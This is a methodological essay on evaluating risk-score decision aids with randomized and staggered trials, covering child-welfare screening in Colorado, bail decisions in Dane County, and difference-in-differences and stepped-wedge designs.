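A p-value of 0.046 means that if the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about one trial in 22. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.099 to one of 0.001, so the data are consistent with a substantial benefit or almost none. The p-value is so close to the conventional threshold of 0.05 that small choices in the analysis could determine whether the result is statistically significant.

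The largest such choice was the index. The original plan, recorded in August 2020 in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists post their plans for trials, listed hospital visits near the end of a long list of outcomes. In September 2022, six months after the trial ended, Grimon and Mills specified which types of visit they would count. They had seen only the codebooks then, not the records, so they could not have picked the types that showed a benefit. But the plan didn't say how to combine the types. They tried several other ways of combining them, including a simple count of visits and a weighted index, and also varied how many days after the report they left out. Every version estimated a reduction in harm, with p-values from 0.027 to 0.100.

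The six types of visit overlap, since a broken arm usually counts as both an injury and a high-priority visit, so the decline in all six is weaker support than it looks. None of the declines reaches the 0.05 threshold alone. The outcomes from the agency's own records, which were also in the original plan, showed no detectable change. Children in the access group were about as likely to be the subject of a new report, or to go into foster care, as those in the comparison group. However, the trial was much too small to detect a modest change in removals, and new reports are a noisy measure of harm, as they were in Allegheny County.

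The average effect may also come from very few children. The share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index was 60% lower with access to the score, a result the researchers had not planned to test. That is roughly 20 fewer children in a group whose harm index ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above average. If access to the score reduced harm by about six standard deviations for each of 20 children, that would account for the whole average effect.

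If the result is real, the benefit must have come from switching visits between families, since the number of investigations didn't change. Even if workers switched visits for as many as 5% of children (a sixth of those they investigated), a visit would need to reduce harm by one standard deviation more for the newly chosen children than for those they replaced. That is more than twice the gap between children who went into foster care and other children. An effect that large is possible if a few visits prevented a long series of hospital admissions, but it seems unlikely because workers mostly didn't follow the tool's score.

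The software that assigned families also had two faults. Until March 2021, it overwrote some families' assignments, and the researchers had to exclude 238 children whose original group they could not recover. The attempted fix introduced the second fault. For children with no mother on record, the software assigned siblings separately, then moved the whole family into the access group if any sibling was assigned to it. Three siblings therefore had a 1 in 8 chance of ending up in the comparison group (½ × ½ × ½) instead of 1 in 2.

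Large families without a recorded mother were thus overrepresented in the access group, and a simple comparison would have confounded the effects of the score with differences between family types. Assignment was still random among families of the same size, so comparing each of these families only with others of the same size, as the analysis did, was a sound correction.

The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that 80 children moved from the comparison group to the access group during the trial when families recombined. Grimon and Mills recalculated the result assuming that children who had switched groups had no relevant hospital visits. The estimated reduction shrank to 0.041, with a p-value of 0.101. The assumption is deliberately extreme, but the recalculation shows that 80 children are enough to move the result across the threshold for statistical significance.

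Some of the paper's earlier findings did not hold up. Grimon and Mills reported 32% fewer hospitalizations for injuries in an abstract for a January 2024 conference session (American Economic Association, *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services*, 2024). The reduction is 29% in the later paper's abstract but 21% in its main table and conclusion. The 29% probably refers to children reported in the trial's first year, whom the researchers could follow for longer, because the abstract also gives a 0.06 reduction in harm, which matches the result for that group. There is a good argument for preferring the estimate for these children, but the plan did not single them out, and the figure for all children is 21%.

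The 2024 abstract also reported that workers with access to the score investigated fewer high-risk children and more low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills later traced this pattern to 544 children whose reports went to an overflow meeting where nobody consulted the tool, and it disappeared when they removed those children. They also withdrew a claim of strong statistical evidence that the score narrowed gaps in harm between groups of children, after finding an error in how a software command handled the data. The estimates still point toward smaller gaps, but the difference could be due to chance.

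The finding on race and investigations needs similar care. Among children with below-average scores, teams without access to the score investigated Black children far more often than other children. The gap nearly closed when teams could see the score. But only 170 of the 4,681 children were recorded as Black, and some groups in the comparison had as few as 23 children. In the planned analysis, which used the full range of scores instead of splitting them into high and low, the gap narrowed less, and the change could easily be due to chance.

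Contamination is less of a concern, though the trial couldn't rule it out. If investigating access families had taken resources away from comparison families, the comparison families should have done worse on days when the team saw more scores. They didn't, but the estimate is too imprecise to exclude an effect almost as large as the main result. Any learning by workers would have made the score look less useful than it was.

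The trial is good evidence that access to the score did not cause substantial harm, and moderate evidence that it prevented some harm. The size of the benefit is much less certain.

### What the algorithm would have done alone

The trial had no group where the algorithm decided, but Grimon and Mills estimated what might have happened in one. They took the comparison group and imagined that the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Each child then falls into one of four groups:

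- *The workers and the algorithm both choose to investigate, or both choose not to.* These two groups need no estimate, because the hospital records already show what happened.
- *The workers investigated, and the algorithm would not have.* The researchers assumed that these children would have been no worse off without the visit, which favors the algorithm.
- *The workers did not investigate, and the algorithm would have.* The researchers subtracted an assumed benefit of a visit from the harm that the child suffered, down to a minimum of no hospital visits, and repeated the calculation for a range of assumed benefits.

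Even with these generous assumptions, the estimated harm was lower when workers decided with the score than when the algorithm decided alone, as long as a visit reduced harm by less than one standard deviation. If visits were more effective, the two were about equal. In both cases, the difference could have been due to chance. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm complement each other. A safer conclusion is that the county would not clearly have benefited from letting the algorithm decide alone.

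They also considered a milder rule that would require an investigation for the highest-scoring children. Among children with a score of 20 whom workers had not investigated, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked the score, but only 0.1 above when they had it. Mandatory investigations might have helped a great deal if workers couldn't see the scores, but would add little once they could. This comparison involves few children (p = 0.07).

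The fairness estimate relies on the fewest assumptions because it depends only on whom the algorithm would have chosen, not on what a visit achieves. Investigating the algorithm's top 30% would have subjected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children to investigation than workers did on their own.

### Randomizing by team and day in Douglas County

Douglas County, also in Colorado, introduced a similar score in a year-long randomized trial that began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The center, a research group in Auckland, built the tools for both counties. It saw room for improvement in Douglas County because, when its researchers scored old reports, they found that staff had declined to investigate many of the highest-risk children and had investigated many of the lowest-risk ones (*Implementing a Child Welfare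 Decision Aide in Douglas County*, 2019).

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated this trial. The lottery assigned access to a whole team for a day, so a team's meeting either had scores or didn't. This prevents workers from applying what they learned from one family's score to the next family in the same meeting. Grimon and Mills point out the drawback that a family enters the lottery again each time someone reports it.

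Repeat reports are common. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the average child was the subject of 2.2 reports. If each report is randomized separately, the chance that a team has seen a family's score is 50% after one report, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. If a family gets the whole benefit once a team has seen its score, half of the families first assigned to the comparison group would have received it by the second report. Comparing families by their first assignment would then show only half of the true effect. By the third report, it would show a quarter.

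The design still works well for measuring how the score changes the team's immediate decision, which is made before any new random draw. For outcomes over the following year, keeping each household in one group is better, but the software must then handle families splitting up and recombining, which the other trial's software failed to do.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), who summarize this result in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, describe the score's overall impact as modest. To find out why, they studied transcripts of 41 team meetings that covered 207 reports, some with scores and some without. Workers welcomed a score that agreed with them and dismissed middling scores as uninformative. One called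 a 12 "a very neutral number." When a score contradicted them, they usually explained it away, for instance by saying that it gave too much weight to the family's past. A high score changed a team's decision only twice.

The timing of the score may explain part of this. Douglas County told its teams to discuss the report and reach an assessment before they opened the score, so following the score could mean changing their minds. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before deliberating. The counties, workers and years differ too, so this is only a guess, but an organization could test it by randomizing when staff see the score.

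*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a third trial of access, which found a different pattern. It randomized access to a risk score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors with the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, with little change for other children, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Because the score prompted more action, whether it improved decisions depends on how the county weighs a needless removal against a missed danger. Maltreatment reports are also less independent of the supervisors' decisions than hospital records are. A child in foster care no longer lives with the reported family, so new reports about that family's treatment of the child would probably become rarer even if the removal had been a mistake.

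## Counting wrong decisions when only one outcome is seen

The Colorado researchers could count hospital visits for every child in the trial, whichever way the social workers decided. A court that sets bail has no such record. If a judge releases a defendant on his written promise to return, the court learns whether police arrest him again before his trial, but if the judge demands cash, nobody learns what he would have done if released without paying. Some defendants pay and go home, but having money at stake may change how they behave.

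Because of the selective labels problem, a court making bail decisions can count its false negatives, the people it released whom police then arrested, but not its false positives. A harmless person who had to post cash looks the same in the records as a dangerous one. Banks have the same problem with the loan applicants they turn down, and employers with the candidates they reject.

The obvious substitute is the rearrest rate among the people whom the court releases, but that rate can fall while decisions get worse. Suppose a court hears 2,000 cases, and a lottery picks 1,000 of them in which the judge sees a score. These results are invented:

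| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested again | 150 | 130 |
| Released, not arrested again | 500 | 480 |
| Asked for cash | 350 | 390 |

The rearrest rate among released defendants falls from 23.1% (150 of 650) to 21.3% (130 of 610), but the judge also required cash bail from 40 more people. Whether the score improved the judge's decisions depends on how many of those 40 would have avoided rearrest without cash bail.

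### What the lottery makes equal

Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that a randomized trial can answer that question without anyone observing the missing outcomes. Let Y be 1 if police would arrest the defendant again after a simple release, and 0 if they would not. Let D be 1 if the judge demands cash and 0 if the judge releases the defendant. Every case then falls into one of four cells:

| | Would be arrested again (Y = 1) | Would not be (Y = 0) |
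|---|---|---|
| Released (D = 0) | False negative, visible | True negative, visible |
| Asked for cash (D = 1) | True positive, hidden | False positive, hidden |

The right-hand column contains everyone who would have stayed out of trouble. The judge's decision moves people up and down that column but can't change how many people are in it, because it is a fact about the defendants. And since a lottery formed the two groups, the column makes up the same share of each group, apart from chance:

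false positives with the score + true negatives with the score = false positives without it + true negatives without it

Rearranging this gives:

change in false positives = −(change in true negatives)

If the score leads the judge to release 20 fewer harmless people, then the judge must have asked 20 more harmless people for cash. The court can count true negatives, so it can work out the change in false positives without identifying a single one. Adding the change in false negatives, and weighting false positives by their relative cost ℓ, gives the whole result:

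change in risk = change in Pr(Y = 1, D = 0) − ℓ × change in Pr(Y = 0, D = 0)

In the invented court, suppose that x of the 350 people asked for cash without the score would have stayed out of trouble. The judge made 150 + x errors without the score. With it, the judge made 130 false negatives and x + 20 false positives, which is also 150 + x. Whatever x is, it drops out of the comparison. The verdict then depends only on ℓ:

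| Cost of a false positive relative to a false negative | Change from false negatives | Change from false positives | Net change in cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ = 0.5 | −20 | +10 | −10 (better) |
| ℓ = 1 | −20 | +20 | 0 |
| ℓ = 2 | −20 | +40 | +20 (worse) |

A court that thinks needless bail is twice as bad as a mistaken release should conclude that the score made its decisions worse, even though the rearrest rate among released defendants fell.

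The method leaves x unknown, so the court learns how much its number of errors changed but not the total. It couldn't tell a judge who makes 200 errors per 1,000 cases from one who makes 450.

### What the method assumes

As in any good trial, the tool must be assigned at random, every case must have some chance of landing in either group, and the tool's presence in one case must not affect the decision in another. The tool must also affect the outcome only through the decision being counted, which is a more demanding condition. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this a single-blinded design, meaning that defendants don't know whether the judge saw a recommendation.

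Suppose that the score changes none of the judge's decisions, but that a probation office also sees it and supervises released defendants better as a result, preventing 10 arrests per 1,000 cases. The number of released defendants who are arrested again falls from 150 to 140, and the number who are not rises from 500 to 510. At ℓ = 1, the formula gives 20 fewer wrong decisions, when the true change is zero, because it counts each prevented arrest as both a false negative avoided and a false positive avoided.

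The method's main advantage is that researchers don't need to know why the judge decided as he did. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, used an earlier approach that sorted defendants into three types. "Safe" defendants stay out of trouble whatever the judge decides, "risky" ones offend either way, and "preventable" ones offend only if released. To estimate how a tool changed decisions for each type, they had to assume that their data included everything relevant that the judge knew. They acknowledged that this was unlikely to hold if, for example, the judge heard in court that a defendant had a job or family nearby. The later method doesn't need this assumption because it considers only what would happen after a release.

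Without a lottery, the problem is harder. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers cases where a judge sees more than the recorded data. In those cases, the data can only narrow an algorithm's performance to a range. An exact answer requires an assumption much like the one that Imai and colleagues doubted.

### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the formula to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison. The county worked with Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab to test the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor score that Mecklenburg County had adopted. The lottery ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

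*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes the hearings, in which a court officer called a commissioner saw 20 to 40 arrested people in an afternoon, for three to seven minutes each. The commissioner chose between a signature bond, which requires no money up front, and cash bail. Defendants given cash bail could still go home if they deposited the money.

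A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Staff printed the scores and a recommendation for the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer in even-numbered cases, and their software blocked the printing in odd-numbered ones. Staff calculated the scores in every case, so the researchers know what the recommendation would have been even when the commissioner didn't see it.

Assigning cases by odd or even case number is a crude way to randomize, but it suited a county that had never run a trial. The researchers worried that a complicated procedure might break down, delay a hearing and keep someone in jail longer. Because the court clerk usually read out the case number, anyone in the room could notice a missing printout. But a person arrested twice could end up in both groups, so the analysis used only each person's first case in the study, which left 1,891 cases from the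 trial's first year.

The lottery was especially valuable because the county was making other changes, whose effects a before-and-after comparison would have confused with those of the score. In the year before the trial, the county cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48. During the trial, it stopped requiring drug tests of every released defendant and began texting reminders of court dates to those under supervision.

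Commissioners did take some notice of the score. They went against its recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they couldn't see it and 24.5% when they could. This changed who had to post cash more than how many did, as the counts that Imai and colleagues published from a slightly older version of the data show:

| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) | Change per 1,000 cases |
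|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime recorded | 211 | 202 | −10.7 |
| Signature bond, no new crime recorded | 494 | 503 | +6.7 |
| Cash bail | 238 | 243 | +3.9 |

By this formula, false negatives fell by 10.7 per 1,000 cases. False positives fell by 6.7, the same amount that true negatives rose. If both errors count the same, commissioners made 17.4 fewer wrong decisions per 1,000 cases with the score. Because they released almost the same share of people in both groups, the two kinds of error fell together, and no choice of ℓ would reverse the result.

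Chance could easily have produced a change that small. A simple calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 90 fewer errors per 1,000 cases to about 55 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the defendants' recorded characteristics, which should narrow the range, and still found no significant change in errors, either overall or in any race or sex group they examined. Their estimates, which they describe as relatively precise, do exclude a dramatic effect, but the raw counts can't exclude a fairly large improvement.

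### Did the score work only through the bail decision?

The single-blinded condition was less plausible in Dane County than the formal analysis suggests. Imai and colleagues thought it reasonable that defendants would not care, and might not know, whether the commissioner had seen a score. But according to Greiner and colleagues, the commissioner usually mentioned the score when announcing the decision in front of the defendant. If he forgot, a member of staff often brought it up. According to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the county also told defendants in custody that they were part of a study. Many defendants therefore probably knew whether the commissioner had seen a score, although it's hard to see why a number read out in a five-minute hearing would change whether someone commits a crime months later.

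Supervision is a more plausible route. The county's pretrial services office monitored some released defendants through check-ins and phone calls. It normally set the level of monitoring directly from the score's recommendation in even-numbered cases, but used its own judgment in odd-numbered cases. This is the same kind of second path as the hypothetical probation office above, and it could bias the count of errors in either direction, depending on which group had better supervision.

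The bias is probably small, because few defendants were supervised. *Pretrial Justice Collaborative Descriptive & Racial Disparity Analysis* (2023), from the American social policy research organization MDRC, reports that commissioners referred only 12% of assessed cases to the office between June 2017 and February 2021. An organization planning such a trial could avoid the problem by showing the score only to the person whose decision it wants to evaluate.

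### What the score would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the score decided, and the formula can't fill the gap, because it compares two sets of decisions that people actually made. The data can still limit how well the score could have done. In the 943 cases where commissioners had no score, their decisions compare with its recommendations like this:

| | Score recommended signature bond | Score recommended cash |
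|---|---|---|
| Commissioner chose signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Commissioner chose cash | 89 | 149 |

The commissioner and the score agreed in 659 cases, so any errors there are common to both and cancel out of the comparison. In 195 cases, the commissioner released someone for whom the score recommended cash bail, so the records show which was right. The uncertainty comes entirely from the remaining 89 people, for whom the score recommended release but the commissioner did not grant it.

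Suppose, for illustration, that police arrested 60 of the 195 again, which is close to the 30% rate among everyone the commissioners released. Following the score would have avoided those 60 false negatives and created 135 false positives. Now let u be the unknown number of the 89 who would have offended if released. Following the score would have added u false negatives and removed 89 − u false positives. The net changes are:

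- *False negatives:* u − 60, which is anywhere from 60 fewer to 29 more.
- *False positives:* 135 − (89 − u) = 46 + u, which is anywhere from 46 more to 135 more.

Using the score alone would therefore have led to needless cash requirements more often, whatever u is, but it could have raised or lowered the number of false negatives. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. The finding about false positives is robust, because the score could have matched the commissioners only if police had rearrested at least 106 of the 195 (54%).

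The researchers narrowed the range further by using the other half of the trial. Commissioners who saw the score agreed with it more often, leaving only 70 of 948 cases unresolved. Because the lottery made the two groups alike, outcomes seen in one group help to infer those hidden in the other.

Which decision-maker is better then depends on ℓ. In the illustration, the score's best case is u = 0, with 60 fewer false negatives and 46 more false positives. Even then, it does worse than the commissioners if a false positive is more than 60/46, or about 1.3, times as bad as a false negative. In the real data, after allowing for chance, the commissioners were clearly better when ℓ was at least 1.78. Below that, the trial doesn't show which was better. The score wasn't clearly better at any value of ℓ the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

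The paper's abstract reports that replacing the judge with an algorithm worsens classification performance. The evidence supports this well for needless cash bail. If the two errors count equally, the overall comparison is inconclusive, although the score alone made significantly more errors among non-white defendants. For white defendants and for women, the result was unclear at every value of ℓ.

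The score's poor results are also partly due to where the county set the threshold for recommending cash. The recommendations came from a local formula that combines the risk scores with the county's own policies and resources. The formula recommended cash in about 36% of cases, while commissioners demanded it in about 25%. A stricter rule will usually produce more false positives, even if it ranks people by risk just as well. A fairer test of the score's predictions would adjust the threshold until the formula recommended cash as often as commissioners demanded it.

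This kind of analysis can evaluate tools that nobody had when the trial ran, because a researcher only needs to know what the tool would have recommended in each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, a freely available language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was also harsher than the commissioners and would have produced many more false positives. Llama 3 is far behind current models and was given none of what the commissioners heard in court, so this result is weak evidence of how a better-informed model would do today. Researchers could use the trial's cases to test one.

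The best simple rule the researchers found was to show the score only for defendants with fairly high scores for both missing court and new crime, plus a warning flag for violence. This rule would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

### The final results

The full trial took until January 2024 to report. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the score had shifted commissioners' decisions modestly toward its recommendations. The shift is easiest to see among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime:

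| Decision, for defendants with a score of 5 | Score available | Score not available | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% | −13 |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% | +11 |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% | +2 |

Police or prosecutors recorded new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial and the measures of racial fairness also did not differ significantly.

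Jason Hanson, the commissioner who conducted most of the hearings, told the researchers in December 2019, before any results, that the score was "the best tool I have" and had improved his decisions. When they asked, he said he would be "astonished" if it had no effect on crime, court attendance or time in jail. He may still have been right that it made his job easier or his decisions more consistent. The interim report found that bail amounts varied less when the score was available.

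### How to read a null result

Danser and colleagues write that the score "simply had no effect" and that the one-point difference is most likely due to chance. The difference isn't statistically significant, which means that a difference of this size would be unsurprising if the score did nothing. But it might also be unsurprising if the score did a little good or a little harm, so the result doesn't establish either claim.

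The confidence interval is more useful than the verdict on statistical significance. Ben-Michael and colleagues say their 1,891 cases are about 40% of the trial, which implies about 4,700 in all. With half of the cases in each group and a new-crime rate of around 27%, the margin of error for the difference between groups is about 2.5 percentage points. The trial is therefore consistent with the score leading to anything from about 15 fewer to about 35 more defendants per 1,000 committing new crimes. A county can be confident that the score did not cut new crime by a fifth, or 54 per 1,000, but can't tell whether it cut new crime by 10 per 1,000.

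The printouts reached the courtroom, the commissioners read them, and their decisions changed. This rules out the most common explanation for why advice doesn't improve outcomes, which is that people ignored the tool. Danser and colleagues suggest two other explanations and describe both as their best guesses.

The score may not have predicted well in Dane County. Among defendants who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. But the selective labels problem affects this evidence too. If commissioners held the most worrying of the high-scoring defendants and released the rest, those released would be more likely to appear in court than their scores suggest, and the score would look less accurate than it was. The small difference is a reason to doubt the score, but it can't show how badly the score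 predicted.

The other explanation is that bail itself does little. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not if they had to post cash, and that the other 95% would behave the same either way. Imai and colleagues call the first group "preventable" cases. The interim data make this estimate easy to believe, since 22% of the people who got cash bail without the score later had a new crime recorded, compared with 30% of those released on a signature.

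If the estimate is right, the trial had little chance of finding an effect. In the interim data, the score raised agreement with its recommendations by 5.6 percentage points, or 56 decisions per 1,000. If 5% of the defendants in those decisions responded to bail, the score could have changed the behavior of about three people per 1,000. Some of these changes would have been for the worse, because the score also led commissioners to release people. The total could be higher only if the score was unusually good at identifying the few people whom bail affects, but its designers built it to predict who will offend, not who responds to bail.

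A trial would need about 340,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three per 1,000. Dane County assessed fewer than 9,000 cases in nearly four years, according to MDRC, so it would have to run the lottery for more than 200 years.

The estimate also separates two questions that the trial's null results seem to answer together. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked whether commissioners became better at demanding cash from the people who would otherwise offend, while Danser and colleagues asked whether fewer people offended. If bail deters almost nobody, commissioners could have improved without reducing offending, because the formula counts bail for a future offender as correct even when it prevents nothing. Better prediction would then do little except spare people who would not offend from bail and jail, and the trial found no change in days in jail either.

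Before buying a tool, an organization can check whether its records or an earlier experiment suggest that the decision affects the outcome. If they suggest it rarely does, a more accurate decision will rarely change the outcome either, and the money would be better spent on finding an intervention that works.

Two features of the trial may also have hidden some of the score's benefit. Hanson said that as he got used to the score, he became better at guessing it in cases where he couldn't see it. If so, the comparison group got part of the treatment. He could also look up much of the same criminal history himself. Since one person made most of the decisions, the trial is much better evidence about that courtroom than about courts where judges know less about each defendant or disagree more.

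These caveats limit how far the null result generalizes, but they don't show that the score improved outcomes in Dane County. The trial is strong evidence against large gains from this score in a similar court, but weak evidence about a more accurate tool or a decision that has more effect on what people do.

### Giving everyone the score before the results

Dane County acted before the trial had reported any results. Clark-Bernhardt's memo of December 20, 2019 announced that staff would print the score for all eligible defendants from January 3, 2020. The interim report followed in August 2020, based on roughly a fifth of the information the trial would produce, and the final results came four years after the change.

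This did not spoil the trial, because commissioners had already made the bail decisions it compared, and the researchers could keep following those defendants. But it ended the county's only fair comparison, so when the pandemic disrupted the courts in March 2020, nobody could tell whether the score had become more or less useful. The county also couldn't collect more cases to narrow the margin of error. Continuing to withhold the score in odd-numbered cases would have cost almost nothing, since the staff and software were already in place.

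Extending the score to everyone wasn't reckless, because nothing in the data suggested that it did harm. But producing it took two full-time staff, and the county kept paying for it even though its own trial would later fail to find a benefit. The county had set out to avoid this. In Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024), Carlo Esqueda, the council's chair, said that without local testing even a recommended practice could have unforeseen results. After the council heard the findings, a staff shortage halted its committee work for the rest of the year. Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reported that the score had not improved outcomes and announced no change in its use.

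## Staggered rollouts across sites

Dane County began using its score for all defendants on the same day, which left no comparison group. Large organizations usually can't introduce a tool everywhere at once, because the people who install the software and train the staff can only be in a few places at a time. A tool may reach the last hospital in a health system years after the first, and until then the waiting hospitals show what happens to patients without it. Companies that introduce a job test office by office can make the same kind of comparison. A *staggered rollout* can provide a usable comparison even if nobody planned an experiment, but it needs stronger assumptions than a lottery does.

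### Waiting sites as the comparison

Suppose staff at one hospital make the right decision in 70% of cases before a tool arrives and in 76% the year after. At a hospital still waiting for the tool, the figure goes from 60% to 64% over the same period. The first hospital improved by 6 points and the second by 4, so the estimated effect of the tool is 2 points. Economists call this *difference-in-differences*. The method works even though the second hospital does worse in both years, as long as the first would also have improved by 4 points without the tool. This assumption is called parallel trends.

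An interrupted time series estimates those 4 points from the hospital's own past data. A hospital still waiting for the AI usually gives a better estimate, since a pandemic or a new national guideline affects it too.

With many sites and many adoption dates, researchers have usually put everything into one regression:

Yₛₜ = αₛ + γₜ + βDₛₜ + εₛₜ

Here Yₛₜ is the outcome at site s in period t, and Dₛₜ is 1 if that site has the tool in that period and 0 if it doesn't. The other terms are:

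- αₛ, the site effect: how much better or worse site s does than other sites in every period.
- γₜ, the period effect: whatever happened to all the sites in period t.
- β, the effect of the tool.
- εₛₜ: everything else that moved that site's result in that period.

Site effects control for lasting differences between hospitals, and period effects control for events they share, but neither controls for a trend that only some sites have. If the best-run hospitals volunteer first and were already improving faster than the others, the estimated effect of the tool will include that faster improvement. Researchers can check whether early and late sites had parallel trends before any site adopted the tool, but parallel trends before adoption don't prove that they would have stayed parallel without it.

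### How a helpful tool can appear to do nothing

This regression needs more than parallel trends, although most of its users long thought that assumption was enough. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021) explain why it isn't in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*. They found the regression in 26 of the 100 most cited papers that the *American Economic Review* published from 2015 to 2019.

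The smallest case that goes wrong has two hospitals and three periods. In this invented example, nothing changes except the tool, which raises a score for decision quality as follows:

| Gain from the tool (points) | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | not adopted | 2 | 6 |
| Hospital B | not adopted | not adopted | 2 |

The tool helps both hospitals, and A's staff get better at using it. The regression estimate is the average of two comparisons:

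- *From period 1 to period 2,* A adopts and rises by 2 points while B stays level. The difference is +2, which is correct.
- *From period 2 to period 3,* B adopts and rises by 2 points. Meanwhile A, which already has the tool, rises by 4, from 2 to 6. The difference is −2.

The average is zero, although the true gain averages 3.3 points over the three hospital-periods with the tool. The second comparison treats A as an untreated control, so A's continued improvement is subtracted from the tool's estimated effect. The economists Borusyak and Jaravel named this a "forbidden comparison." The estimate is A's gain in period 2, plus half of B's gain in period 3, minus half of A's gain in period 3 (2 + 1 − 3 = 0). If A had gained 8 points in period 3 instead of 6, the estimate would have been negative, wrongly implying that the tool did harm.

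The error can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose both hospitals gain 6 points when they adopt, but A's gain fades to 2 in period 3. The first comparison now gives 6. The second gives 10, because B rises by 6 while A falls by 4. The regression estimates an effect of 8 points, more than either hospital ever gained. Effects faded in Kentucky and partly faded in Allegheny County, so an evaluator should take this case seriously.

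The problem disappears if each hospital's gain stays constant over time, even if some hospitals gain more than others. But a constant effect is an unsafe assumption for AI advice, because people learn to use a tool or grow tired of it, and vendors update it.

### Comparing only with sites that have not adopted

The newer estimators avoid the error by choosing the comparison sites explicitly. The best known, by Callaway and Sant'Anna, groups sites by adoption date and computes a separate effect for each group in each later period. According to *Risk-Set Transported Synthetic Control with Difference-in-Differences Adjustment under Staggered Treatment Adoption* (2026), the comparison sites are either those that never adopt or those that have not adopted yet. The researcher then averages the separate effects with weights suited to the question, such as the number of patients at each site.

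In the two-hospital example, this method compares A with B in period 2 and correctly estimates a 2-point effect. It gives no estimate for period 3, because every hospital has the tool by then. The 6-point gain is real, but the data can't separate it from the effects of anything else that might have changed in period 3. *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) states that, in general, when the only controls are sites that haven't adopted yet, the estimates stop in the period before the last group adopts. An organization that wants to know whether a benefit lasts two years therefore has to keep at least a few sites waiting for two years. If every site gets the tool within six months, the organization can measure only the effect of the first few months.

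Dropping comparisons also makes the estimates noisier. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) treats this as a trade-off between bias and variance, and proposes tests for whether the simple regression is safe in a given dataset. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), a survey of the field, argues that negative weights are not disqualifying. Parallel trends is itself only an approximation, it reasons, so avoiding one kind of error regardless of the consequences makes little sense. That is reasonable for a study with few sites and a steady effect, but for a new tool whose users are still learning, the newer estimator should be the main analysis. A large gap between its result and the simple regression's would suggest that the effect is changing over time.

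### The stepped-wedge trial

All of these methods depend on parallel trends, and the best way to ensure them is to randomize the order in which sites get the tool. This makes the rollout a *stepped-wedge trial*, in which all sites start without the tool and another randomly chosen group gets it at each step until all of them have it. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) notes that people choose the design when they think it would be unethical to withhold something from some sites altogether, or when they can't introduce it everywhere at once. Managers also find it easier to accept than an ordinary trial, since every hospital eventually gets the tool. Randomizing the order makes early and late sites alike on average, in both starting points and trends, although this is less reliable with only a handful of sites, as in any cluster trial.

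In this design, the data with the tool come mostly from later dates than the data without it. With four groups of wards and five periods, and one group switching on at the start of each period from the second, the average ward-period with the tool falls two periods later than the average one without it. If the death rate were falling by 0.2 percentage points each period for other reasons, a simple comparison would overstate the tool's benefit by 0.4 points. The analysis must therefore include period effects, as in the regression above, so that it compares wards with and without the tool at the same point in calendar time.

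Randomizing the order doesn't solve the problem of changing effects. Kenny and colleagues worked out how the standard model, which assumes that the full effect appears at once and stays constant, weights the effect at each length of exposure. The weights depend on the number of steps and on a quantity φ, between 0 and 1, that is larger when patients on the same ward are more alike and when each ward has more of them. For four steps and φ = 0.5, their formula gives the weights below, which I have paired with an invented effect that builds up steadily:

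| Periods since the ward got the tool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gain (points) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Weight in the standard model | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

The standard model would estimate a gain of 0.75 points, when the true average is 2.5 and the wards gained more than 0.75 even in their first period. The error grows with ward size because φ increases. With modest similarity between patients (an intracluster correlation of 0.05), φ is 0.34 for 10 patients per ward and period, and 0.72 for 50. *A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects* (2026) found that analysing a gradual effect as an immediate one often produced an error larger than the effect itself.

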